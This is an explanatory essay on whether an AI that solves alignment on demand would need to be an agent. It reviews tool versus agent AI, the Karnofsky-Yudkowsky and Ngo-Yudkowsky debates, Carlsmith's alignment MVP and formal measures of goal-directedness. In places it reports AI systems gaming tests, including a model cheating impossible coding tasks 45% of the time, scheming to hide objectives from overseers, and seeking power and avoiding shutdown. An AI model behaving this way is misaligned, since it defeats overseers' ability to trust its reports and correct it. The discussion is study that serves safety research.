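# Would an AI that solves alignment on demand have to be an agent?

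## The proposal to ask an AI how to align AI

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. The problem arises because developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour indirectly, by choosing a measure of success and having an automatic procedure adjust the system until it scores well. The system may learn something other than what they intended, and the difference may appear only in situations that the training did not cover. While the system is weak, people can usually spot the fault and correct it. If it were better than its overseers at planning, programming and persuasion, they might not see the fault, and a system with the wrong objective would have reason to hide it. Researchers have no accepted method for aligning a system that capable.

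Some people hope that an AI will solve the alignment problem. Alignment is a research problem and AI systems are getting better at research, so a good enough system might solve it. In the strongest version of the proposal, an AI does this on demand, returning a complete, usable solution when someone asks for one. Most actual plans are more gradual. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call automated alignment research "a leading proposal" for aligning artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and sketch how it would work. Developers build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests. They then confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents help produce evidence that a slightly more capable successor is safe, and that successor does the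 same for the next one. People hand over the main responsibility once the agents do better than humans at all the relevant tasks.

*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* calls this process "alignment bootstrapping" and describes it as a central part of the plans of two leading AI developers, DeepMind and Anthropic. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks "we have a real shot" at it, though there are many ways to fail. An earlier essay of his, *AI for AI safety*, ranks it as the most important use of AI for making AI safe.

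The proposal looks circular. The helper must be capable enough to find an answer that human researchers have not found, and safe enough for people to trust its answer. Yet a large part of what they would be asking it for is a way to tell whether a very capable AI is safe. A weak helper is less worrying but may be of little use. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of a system that reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory: people might be able to build it safely, but nobody sees how to use it to save the world. A strong helper could presumably work out what people want from an AI, but it might not tell them, and they might not be able to rely on what it told them.

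Bootstrapping is meant to reduce this circularity. If each system is only slightly more capable than the one before, its predecessor may be able to do the research needed to align it, and people have to establish without AI help only that the first system is trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues make explicit that this first system still has to be trustworthy. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* concludes that current systems are not trustworthy enough to align themselves. It also reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who remains optimistic, concedes that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not really superhuman yet.

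### Oracles, tools and agents

One way to make the helper trustworthy would be to limit what it does. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle that does arithmetic far better than any human. A tool AI computes and displays information or options and leaves every action to people. A navigation app, for example, shows a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent, roughly, chooses its outputs for their effects and would choose differently if those effects changed. A self-driving car brakes because braking prevents a collision, and it takes another street when its planned route is blocked.

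These categories overlap. The word "oracle" describes how a system affects the world, but not how it works internally. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), points out that an oracle could be a tool without agency or a rational agent that can act only by answering. The second kind might choose its answers to influence what the questioner does.

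Bostrom had already examined the idea with two colleagues. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and reviewed various methods of controlling one. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous, and that even this narrow approach presented considerable difficulties.

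### The exchange of 2012

In the same year, Holden Karnofsky proposed doing without an agent. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how to give a powerful AI goals in harmony with human ones, and called such an AI "Friendly". Karnofsky judged the institute unfavourably in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One of his main objections was that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. The wiki entry *Tool AI* credits him with coining the term "tool AI".

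Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, since it does not act to increase any overall quantity. In his general account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a set of data *D*. The tool then reports *A* to a person, along with its probable effects and other actions that score well, whereas the agent executes *A*. Karnofsky believed that in nearly all modern software, programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, and so can make the program summarise the result instead of executing the action.

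He concluded that even an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, could be a tool, and that this should be expected by default. He said he was not highly confident that intelligence always divides into such steps. He also proposed an early form of asking an AI how to align AI: he thought a tool-AGI might help so much in thinking through Friendliness that all previous work on the theory would be moot.

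Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, published a reply within months. He argued that making a tool safe would raise many of the same problems as making an agent safe and would require the same specialists, though he did not claim that a tool was impossible or the wrong choice. Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a program that considers every possible action, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky answered that no real planner can consider every possible action, and that even Google Maps does not check every route. A planner needs shortcuts for deciding which options to examine, and finding them for hard problems takes original research. Computer scientists needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming to develop a method that solves any position of Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A planner that outdid humanity on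 such problems would have to do similar work, including writing new programs of its own.

He found the display step no simpler. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people cannot check for themselves that the protein folds as stated. Programmers could make intelligibility part of the score, but the program would then select explanations by their predicted effect on the reader's mind, and choosing outputs for their effects is characteristic of an agent.

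Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about defaults. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car applies stability control, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because getting human approval is not worth the trouble. He agreed that if an AI could settle the philosophical parts of the problem, one could ask it which AI to build. For that reason, he thought such an AI would be as hard to build as a Friendly AI.

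Karnofsky replied in the comments that developers have repeatedly made readable displays for programs that do not think as people do. Yudkowsky thought the comparison with Google Maps was too generous. He pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and whose outputs were already considerably harder to explain. Karnofsky's basic point still holds, since programmers can choose display over execution where the two steps are separate. But that choice does not determine how much searching the program does, or what kind, before it displays anything, and Yudkowsky's objection is strongest on this point.

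### How developers train a language model

Both men were arguing mostly about programs whose steps a person could write down. The systems that people now hope will do alignment research are built on language models, which are made differently. A language model is a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

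In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm shifts all the model's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict a physics textbook well, a model has to learn a good deal of physics. At this point it only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, since both occur in the data.

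Developers then turn the model into an assistant. They usually train it on examples of good answers first, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete answers, a scorer rates each one, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The ratings may come from people, from a second model that imitates their judgement, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Tasks can also take many steps, with the model repeatedly issuing commands to a computer and reading the results.

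Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, which may not be what the developers wanted. Bowkis and colleagues note that training on human feedback pushes AI-written research towards looking correct to the judges. They also cite an evaluation in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, and the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default.

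The difference between the stages matters for agency. In pretraining, the right answer is already in the data, and the model's outputs can't change it. In reinforcement learning, the outputs produce the result that the scorer rates, so training favours outputs that lead to highly rated results. Researchers disagree about how far this makes a model an agent. It does complicate Karnofsky's two-step program, because in a language model nobody codes a division between the calculation and what follows it. Developers can still choose whether a person reads the model's text or another program carries out the commands in it.

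### Three separate questions

People debating the proposal often conflate three questions: one about the alignment problem itself, one about the order in which AI systems arrive, and one about what people will do.

If solving alignment requires agency in principle, no design, however careful, will yield a system that finds the answer without choosing its outputs for their effects. Before 2012, Yudkowsky leaned toward the view that agency is required. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a passage, quoted by Karnofsky, in which Yudkowsky wrote that even a question-answering AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky found the passage vague and objected that it did not deal with ordinary software, which runs in tool mode. Yudkowsky returned to the question in a long dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021.

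Even if an AI could solve alignment without being an agent, the first AI able to do so may be an agent. That depends on which training methods work soonest and what developers use them for, not just on which designs are possible. The plan Bowkis and colleagues describe uses AI agents from its first step.

People may also build agents even when other kinds of AI are available. Karnofsky had heard a version of this objection about a race for power. He replied that anyone reckless enough to release an agent for that purpose would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness first, so the remedy was security measures. The motive can also be more ordinary. A system administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* wrote that once a program answers a question reliably, he usually gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. If developers of advanced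 AI do the same, a safe oracle would have to deliver its answer, and people would have to use it, before someone else's agent did serious harm.

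## What a solution to alignment would consist of

A solution to alignment could be a theorem, instructions for training a model, a list of experiments, or help with the next piece of work. Each requires different things of the system that produces it, so an argument that one of them requires an agent may fail for another.

### When the problem counts as solved

By Carlsmith's definition, people have solved alignment when four conditions hold. The first, Safety, is that they have avoided a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers become the dominant actors on the planet. The second, Benefits, is that people have access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do, whether or not they use it. The third, Creation, is that they have built superintelligent agents. The fourth, Elicitation, is that they can safely get those agents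 to use their main beneficial abilities, and to perform about as well as the agents would if they were trying their hardest to do the task in the desired way.

Carlsmith says that people who keep control without meeting all four conditions have "avoided" the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and "handled" it if they build them but can safely use them only for a limited purpose, such as mathematics. In either case, they could still get the benefits in some other way, for example from AIs that are not agents. One of the benefits Carlsmith values most is safe, superintelligent help in designing the next generation of AI. An AI that could produce a full solution to alignment on request without being an agent would already be giving that help, so its owners might have less need for the superintelligent agents that the solution was meant for.

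The definition leaves out several things that people sometimes expect of a solution. The techniques don't have to work on the most powerful AI possible, or let a developer keep pace with reckless competitors. Humanity doesn't have to be safe forever, or even for the next few decades, since one developer could solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense while another developer's rogue AI was already at large. The AIs don't have to share human values completely. Carlsmith accepts these gaps because people with safe superintelligent help could use it on the harder goals.

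Carlsmith's earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, add that success does not strictly require anyone to verify that the AI has the right properties, only that it has them. That works as a definition, but people who receive an answer from an AI have to decide whether to act on it, so a usable answer has to tell them how to reach the situation he describes and give them some reason to believe the method will work.

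### Four forms the answer could take

The most ambitious solution would be a mathematical proof that a particular system is aligned, written so that a simple program could check every step. *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (Leike, 2022) sketches what this would take. Researchers would need a formal theory of what it means for a system to be aligned with a person, a fair process for finding out what people value, techniques for training a system to be aligned, and tools for proving that the trained system is. Nobody had such a theory in 2022, and the closest work Leike could name was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical model in which an AI serves a person's preferences while still learning what they are. It failed most of his requirements.

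The proof would be enormous. Leike calculated that for a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, stating the theorem alone would take at least 175 gigabytes, and the theorem would have to cover about 10<sup>10,000</sup> possible inputs. It would also need a learned specification of human values, which might be another neural network with faults of its own. The best methods of the time could verify only that imperceptible changes to an image would not mislead a small image classifier. Leike thought that in practice someone might first have to understand every neuron in the model, then use that knowledge to write a shorter proof.

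To produce such a proof, a system would need great mathematical ability and detailed knowledge of the network. If people also wanted it to supply the theory, it would have to work out what "aligned" should mean, including how to handle inconsistent or biased preferences. The checking program could not help with this, because it can confirm only that the proof establishes the theorem, not that the theorem expresses what people meant.

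A design or training recipe would instead tell developers what to build, which data to use, how to score the model's behaviour, what to test and when to stop. The system that wrote it would have to know a great deal about AI design, probably write code, and predict how a training procedure would affect the behaviour of a model more capable than any yet built, including in situations the training did not cover. It would not have to prove anything. Leike pointed out that with a formal definition of alignment, a program could in theory search through possible training algorithms for those that do well by the definition. Without one, both the system and the people who received its recipe would need some other way to tell a good recipe from a bad one.

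A research programme would consist of hypotheses, experiments to test them, and advice on what to do after each result. An AI could write one without knowing how the experiments would turn out, but it would have to identify what is uncertain and find experiments that could settle it. Carlsmith gives an example. Suppose people can check an AI's answers to physics problems at the two easiest levels but not at the third. They can train it on the easiest problems, see whether its performance carries over to the second level, and treat the result as evidence about the third. A programme would contain many tests like this, with later ones depending on the results of earlier ones.

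The least ambitious form is steady help to human researchers. The AI writes code, suggests ideas, criticises arguments and analyses data, while people decide what to work on and put the results together. No single output amounts to a solution. The system needs to know enough for its current task, and people can discard its mistakes when they notice them.

### The alignment MVP

In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, also from 2022, Leike argued for starting with an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AIs. In business, a minimum viable product is the simplest version of a product that does a useful job. The AI would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster than they do and try many ideas in parallel. It would not need access to the open internet, and it would not have to reveal everything it knew about a subject as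 long as it sometimes said something useful.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* proposed training AI systems to do alignment research, while acknowledging that nobody knew of a solution that would scale indefinitely. In 2023 the company announced a team to pursue this plan, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to episode 24 of the podcast *AXRP* (2023), the team meant to build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher, use it to solve the rest of the problem, and finish within four years.

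Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP" in a stronger sense, for AI that can safely do all the cognitive work in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues for aiming at an MVP on the grounds that an aligned superintelligence would be one, so building an MVP cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build an MVP and have its help with the rest. It is also possible that they could build only the MVP unaided and would need its help to build the superintelligence. The argument does not show that an MVP is much easier to build. Carlsmith believes it is, but he acknowledges the opposing view that building one already involves nearly all the core difficulty of aligning a superintelligence.

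Even in this stronger sense, an MVP is much less than a complete solution. Leike described two ways to keep all future systems aligned. Either alignment research stays permanently ahead, so that each new generation of AI is aligned well enough, or someone finds a comprehensive solution that works at every level of capability. An MVP only has to make the next step possible, which does not require a formal theory of alignment or a settled account of human values. People can also keep supervising it. Carlsmith distinguishes the MVP from what he calls "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the research is safe and good.

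This lower demand leaves open whether the helper must be an agent. One commenter on Leike's proposal named as a crux whether anyone can build a model that has no "inner agents" but is capable of somewhat superhuman alignment research.

### Alignment research and theorem-proving

The dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky opened on the same subject in September 2021. Ngo said he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky partly because, at a certain point, AIs would be doing most of the work. Yudkowsky replied that they would have to do it during, at best, a period of three months to two years when only a few actors had AGI. In that time, he thought, somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act, his term for a deed large enough to stop anyone from later building a catastrophic AI. His example of the power required was self-replicating molecular machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which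 developers train AI. He said the act he actually had in mind was different and easier to align.

Ngo suggested another pivotal act: "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Yudkowsky replied that this would take extreme levels of alignment, and that anyone who could do it safely would be wiser to do something less demanding first. He considered even designing molecular machines lethally dangerous. Solving alignment seemed to require an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous still.

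Ngo thought tasks like solving alignment might be less dangerous, because they involve solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky did not accept the distinction. He said that every output has effects, and that the danger arises when a powerful mind thinks about a subject where harmful strategies are easy to find once the subject is understood. He expected the first usable alignment solution to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI away from such subjects wherever possible.

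Leike's sketch gives this some support, since a theory that copes with biased and inconsistent preferences has to describe how human judgement goes wrong. Carlsmith's definition is less demanding, because it does not require AIs to share human values completely. Carlsmith agrees that alignment research involves a wider and more dangerous range of topics than narrower sciences do. But he points out that frontier models' pretraining text already covers psychology, computer security and the alignment debate itself, so keeping the models off alignment research would not keep them ignorant of these subjects. This is a good reply to a plan that relies on ignorance, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's worry about what a system might find when it works hard on these subjects. On that worry, Carlsmith simply judges that the added risk is worth taking.

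To illustrate a safer task, Yudkowsky imagined that aliens had promised humanity an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of one theorem. The theorem would be only slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC Conjecture in number theory. He said humanity would then have a plausible though uncertain way to save the world. People could build a "shallow" mind that learned a vast number of simple proof patterns by practising against itself, and combine it with a very deep search. This system might find the proof without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as humans do. He did not think that helping to solve alignment significantly resembled this task.

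Ngo had been treating alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem, with theorem-proving as a clearer case to begin from. Yudkowsky rejected that classification but explained why science in general is harder to do safely than proving theorems. Ngo suggested that people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a machine can check a proof, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor. He added that science involves forming hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model the real world. On many interpretations, science also involves designing experiments. To do this, a scientist has to work out what information would be worth having and look for a setup whose consequences would differ depending on which hypothesis is true, which is already a search for actions that have particular effects.

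Ngo answered that these are matters of degree. Some physics equations are barely distinguishable from mathematics, and data from a particle collider is very different from what a body sees and hears as it moves through the world. An AI might solve scientific problems with very little awareness of itself, and good science seems to need far less influence over the world than running a company does. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that an AI that only analysed observations it had no part in producing would be more dangerous than one doing mathematics but perhaps less dangerous than an active scientist. But he couldn't think of a pivotal act that needed only that ability. He also doubted that the amount of influence mattered much compared with the machinery needed to exert any. He said that producing a single mRNA vaccine in the 16th century would not be much easier than producing a hundred million.

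The four forms of answer differ in how many of these features they have. A proof about a fixed network, based on a definition that people have supplied, has almost none. A training recipe depends on hypotheses about how real models learn, and people usually have to judge it. A research programme also requires planning experiments. When the answer is steady help, people can choose which parts of the work to hand over. For instance, they could plan the experiments themselves and give the AI only the results.

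### The chicken-and-egg objection

Late in the second conversation, Yudkowsky said in an aside that he could think of nothing somebody barely smarter than a human could do to change the world's prospects, except build a Friendly AI. He had tried to organise people to build one. He further objected that getting an AI to build it instead would be "full-blown chicken-and-egg", because the AI doing the building would already have to be fully aligned. He had made much the same point to Karnofsky in 2012.

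The objection seems to rest on two premises. The first is that an AI that builds a Friendly AI for people makes many choices they cannot check, so they have to rely on it to choose as they would wish. The second is that an AI they can rely on to that extent is aligned. Both premises are plausible if the AI does the whole job. If it does only part of the job, how plausible they are depends on how many unchecked choices its output contains.

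Developers who follow a complete training recipe will build whatever it describes, and a flaw may become apparent only once the new system is too capable to correct. Even so, the AI that writes the recipe doesn't have to be "fully aligned". It has to be competent and honest about this one subject, and it could be both without sharing human values in general. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* makes a related point about the hope of giving a superintelligence the values that people would hold after ideal reflection. Carlsmith suspects that an honest question-answerer would probably be enough, if people could also make other AIs' actions depend on its answers. This reduces how much alignment people need before they can rely on an AI to solve the rest, but they would still need a reason to believe its answers.

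The objection has little force against a proof if people state the theorem themselves. A sound checker rejects any invalid step, so a proof that passes is valid even if the AI that wrote it is hostile. But if the AI also writes the definition of alignment, the objection applies in full, because the checker would not catch a mistake or a trick in the definition.

If the AI delivers a research programme, people can see how the experiments turn out, and a false hypothesis has some chance of failing. But the AI chooses the experiments, and the programme could omit the one that would have exposed a problem. Carlsmith denies that using an AI to solve alignment is paradoxical. He argues that people might not need many new ideas about alignment to build an AI that produces them, just as they would not necessarily have to do much physics to build an AI that does physics research. He is cautiously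 optimistic that building such an AI, an "alignment MVP", mainly requires a lot of experimental work of the kind researchers already do. The comparison with physics is imperfect, because an untrustworthy AI that does alignment research could undermine the method for deciding whether to trust it, which an AI physicist would not. Carlsmith also allows that the MVP might depend on conceptual advances that no experiment can check in time.

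Steady help requires the least trust in the AI, because people can use a partly aligned system if they understand each piece of work before they rely on it. Yudkowsky doubted whether so weak a helper would be of any use, and said that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. Carlsmith suggests that much of the resistance to automating alignment research comes from a similar concern about degree. Critics think that people must make more progress on alignment themselves, before they rely on AI help, than advocates plan to. The progress needed also grows as the work proceeds, because each task that people stop checking adds to the choices they take on trust. By the time they hand the work over, they depend on the helper as much as they would on an AI that wrote a complete recipe for alignment.

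## What it means for a system to be an agent

Unlike a navigation app, a self-driving car chooses its outputs for their effects. People who argue about whether alignment research needs agency usually mean more than this by the word, and they do not all mean the same thing. In his dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo conceded that "agentic" was underspecified almost as soon as he had used it. The word covers at least six properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

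### Six properties

Goal-directed search means looking through possible outputs or plans for those whose results score high by some measure. A chess engine does this with moves. Ngo gave the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, as an example of impressive cognition that works by pattern recognition instead. Yudkowsky agreed, and remarked that no animal consists only of a visual cortex.

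Planning over many steps is a search over sequences of actions in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Long, well-organised output does not prove that a system plans in this way. Ngo pointed out that someone can write a highly polished poem line by line, looking only a few words ahead.

A system has a goal about the outside world if its measure of success depends on what happens beyond its own calculations. A theorem prover has no such goal, because it scores each step by whether it leads towards a valid proof, and events outside mathematics don't change that score. A program that picks advertisements by the sales they bring in has a narrow goal about the outside world.

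Keeping a goal over time is a further ability. Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It would be very good at finding patterns in the data, but after a week or a month it would lose track of what it was doing, because its training had never required long-term memory. Yudkowsky considered limiting memory one of the tactics that reduce danger without making an AI safe. He warned that information about past events can still reach the AI despite such a limit, and that a system may work over longer spans than it trained on. As he remembered it, the language model Transformer-XL trained on about 380 tokens at a time and then worked on about 4,000.

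A system models itself in the world if it represents facts such as that it is an AI and that people are training it. Ngo thought a network would be very unlikely to learn this unless training pushed it in that direction. Yudkowsky distinguished the question of whether an AI must model itself to do science from the question of whether developers might build a system so close to modelling itself that training could find the rest by accident. He thought the second could easily happen if self-modelling were even slightly useful for the task.

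A system's means to act are whatever connects its outputs to the world, such as a robot arm, a bank account or a reader who follows its advice. Developers control these directly, so proposals for oracles and tool AI concentrate on them. Yudkowsky doubted that they make much difference. He saw no obvious gain in safety if people retyped a superintelligence's DNA sequences for molecular machines into an email instead of letting it send them straight to a laboratory.

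### Which properties the safety worry depends on

The worry about a powerful AI depends mainly on it combining strong search with a measure of success in the outside world. The worry rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, serve many different goals. If a system scores plans by their results in the world, plans that secure those means will often score well, and a strong enough search will find them. A weak search would miss them, and nothing in a search confined to proofs would rank them highly. The system also needs some way to affect the world, but any answer that people act on provides one.

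The remaining three properties affect how much harm a system could do and in what way. Planning over many steps makes longer schemes possible. A system that forgets its goal from one day to the next would find it hard to pursue that goal for months, unless it left itself notes. Scheming requires a self-model, since a system cannot hide an objective from overseers if it has no representation of being overseen. Removing all three properties would therefore rule out some of the worst cases, but the system could still give a single harmful answer.

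Yudkowsky's outcome pump is a thought experiment about a machine that has none of the three. Yudkowsky asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine instead of a mind that wants paperclips. The machine emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips later. It has no beliefs and makes no plans, but if the outputs that lead to the most paperclips are instructions for molecular machines that kill the programmers, it emits those instructions. Yudkowsky concluded that the danger comes from which outputs lead to which results, which is a fact about the world, and that it arises whenever a search is strong, however the search works inside.

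Yudkowsky traced the idea to an unpublished story he wrote about time travel in a universe that has to stay consistent. Events had to unfold so that the traveller would have exactly the experiences that led him to cause them. The people who built the time machine died, because otherwise they would not have let him go back. Until then, Yudkowsky had known of two examples of strong general optimisation, human intelligence and biological evolution. He said that this third example made him see what all three had in common.

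No AI could match such a time machine. Yudkowsky noted that it could pick the winning numbers in a physically random lottery, which a superintelligence could do only by rigging the draw. He used the comparison anyway because people tend to imagine a superintelligence missing strategies they can see themselves.

The outcome pump gives us good reason to think that a system can do harm without memory, self-awareness or anything like desire. But the example starts with a strong search over outcomes in the world, so it cannot show whether a trained network would contain one. Ngo asked why training should produce strong general search more often than other systems that score well. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how hard developers optimise, and acknowledged that many AIs trained in the same way are not superintelligent.

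### Selection and control

Ngo also asked whether a footballer dribbling a ball counts as searching. He was referring to a distinction from *Selection vs Control*, in which Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, argued that people use the word "optimiser" for two kinds of process that should be separated. Selection examines many candidates and keeps the best. Control steers a single course of events, with no chance to undo a choice after trying it.

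*Control vs Selection* illustrates the difference with two ways of finding a target. A heat-seeking missile, an example borrowed from Demski, uses control. It keeps turning towards more heat and may eventually reach the target. Someone who could teleport anywhere and back would be using selection if they visited one point after another until they found the target. The essay adds that in selection, much of the work can happen in the optimiser's mind before anything happens in the world.

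Demski was responding to a discussion of mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves optimise. That discussion covered selection and explicitly excluded control, a choice that *Selection vs Control* calls "not obviously right". If only selection counts as optimisation, a question-answering AI that writes its answers without comparing alternatives looks harmless, even if those answers reliably push events in one direction.

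A system could pursue a goal without any part of it running an obvious search at the time. Yudkowsky gives the example of a cat that fails to catch a mouse. The failure leads to small adjustments all over the cat's brain. Next time, the cat draws on the adjusted patterns, which all point towards catching the mouse because past failures shaped them. Yudkowsky warned that someone could inspect every neuron for goal-directedness, find none, and wrongly conclude that the cat isn't goal-directed. Training a neural network also adjusts many small parts after each failure, so someone who looks inside a network for a list of candidate plans and finds none could make the same mistake.

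### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. Dennett called this way of looking at a system the intentional stance. It is attractive because people can use it without deciding whether the system has real desires. For example, a person who knows nothing about chess software can predict that a strong engine will take an undefended queen if that helps it win. Predicting the same move from the electrical signals in the chip would be practically impossible.

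On this stance, agency comes in degrees and depends on how else we could predict the system's behaviour. "It wants the room to be at 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat well, but so does "it switches the heater on below 20 degrees". The stance can also fit something by accident. Someone could describe a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as trying to stop the water.

### A test for adaptation

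The rock example comes from *Discovering Agents* (2022), in which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues wanted a definition of agents that excludes it. They started from another phrase of Dennett's, that agents are systems whose outputs are "moved by reasons". A firm, for example, sets a price because it expects that price to bring a profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably charge something else. The rock, by contrast, would stay the same size if the pipe became wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

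This can serve as an experiment. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. If the experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, going right yields the cheese with probability 0.30 and going left with probability 0.70. A mouse that chooses its direction in order to get the cheese will switch to the left once it learns of the change.

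To find out what the mouse is after, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, then alters the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that identifies which variables in a system are decisions and which are the objectives behind them. They prove that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally and learns of the changes.

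Under this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems that developers build by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to new consequences, but the finished system generally does not, because its learned behaviour is fixed. They take this to show that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

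Kenton and colleagues also used the test to re-examine a safety proposal. A system that recommends content may push users towards extreme views, because people with such views are easier to predict. An earlier paper suggested rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. They point out that developers commonly build such a model from past clicks, so a change in how people react to content changes the predictions, and through them the recommendations. By their test, the system may still be influencing users in a goal-directed way. A question-answering AI could have the same problem if its developers train it on scores from a model that imitates human judges.

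### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>D</sub> ( log π′(D | Pa<sub>D</sub>) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

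Here *U* is a utility function, which expresses the proposed goal by assigning a score to each outcome. π is the system's actual behaviour, and *D* is one of its decisions. Pa<sub>D</sub> is the information the decision can depend on, |dom(D)| is the number of options, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over the system's actual behaviour. Each π′ is a model of how something pursuing *U* would behave. The measure includes a model for every possible level of success, to avoid assuming that only perfect performers have goals. Each model uses the most random behaviour that achieves its level of success, so the only assumptions are the goal and the level of skill.

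Suppose a mouse can tell which of two paths has cheese, and it takes that path 80% of the time. The proposed goal gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Each model mouse takes the cheese path with probability e<sup>β</sup>/(e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>), where β expresses how reliably it pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows the probability approaches 1. The model that best predicts the real mouse also takes the cheese path 80% of the time, which happens when β = log 2.

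The average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. For an observer who assumes a coin toss, it is log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always takes the cheese path scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because random choices are just as unlikely to produce that pattern. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

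Scores add up over successive decisions, so ten perfect choices between two paths earn 6.9. The score therefore measures an amount of evidence, and larger problems offer more of it. Doubling all the rewards does not change the score. A system always scores zero for goals about parts of the world it cannot affect.

Observers who do not know a system's goal can choose a feature of the world and search for the goal involving that feature that best predicts the system's behaviour. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a windy grid towards a goal region while avoiding a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the goal region from one square to four, the best agent's score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal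 squares, as though only those counted. Its success at the official goal could not show this. In a more capable system, the difference between the goal developers wrote and the goal that fits the behaviour could matter a great deal.

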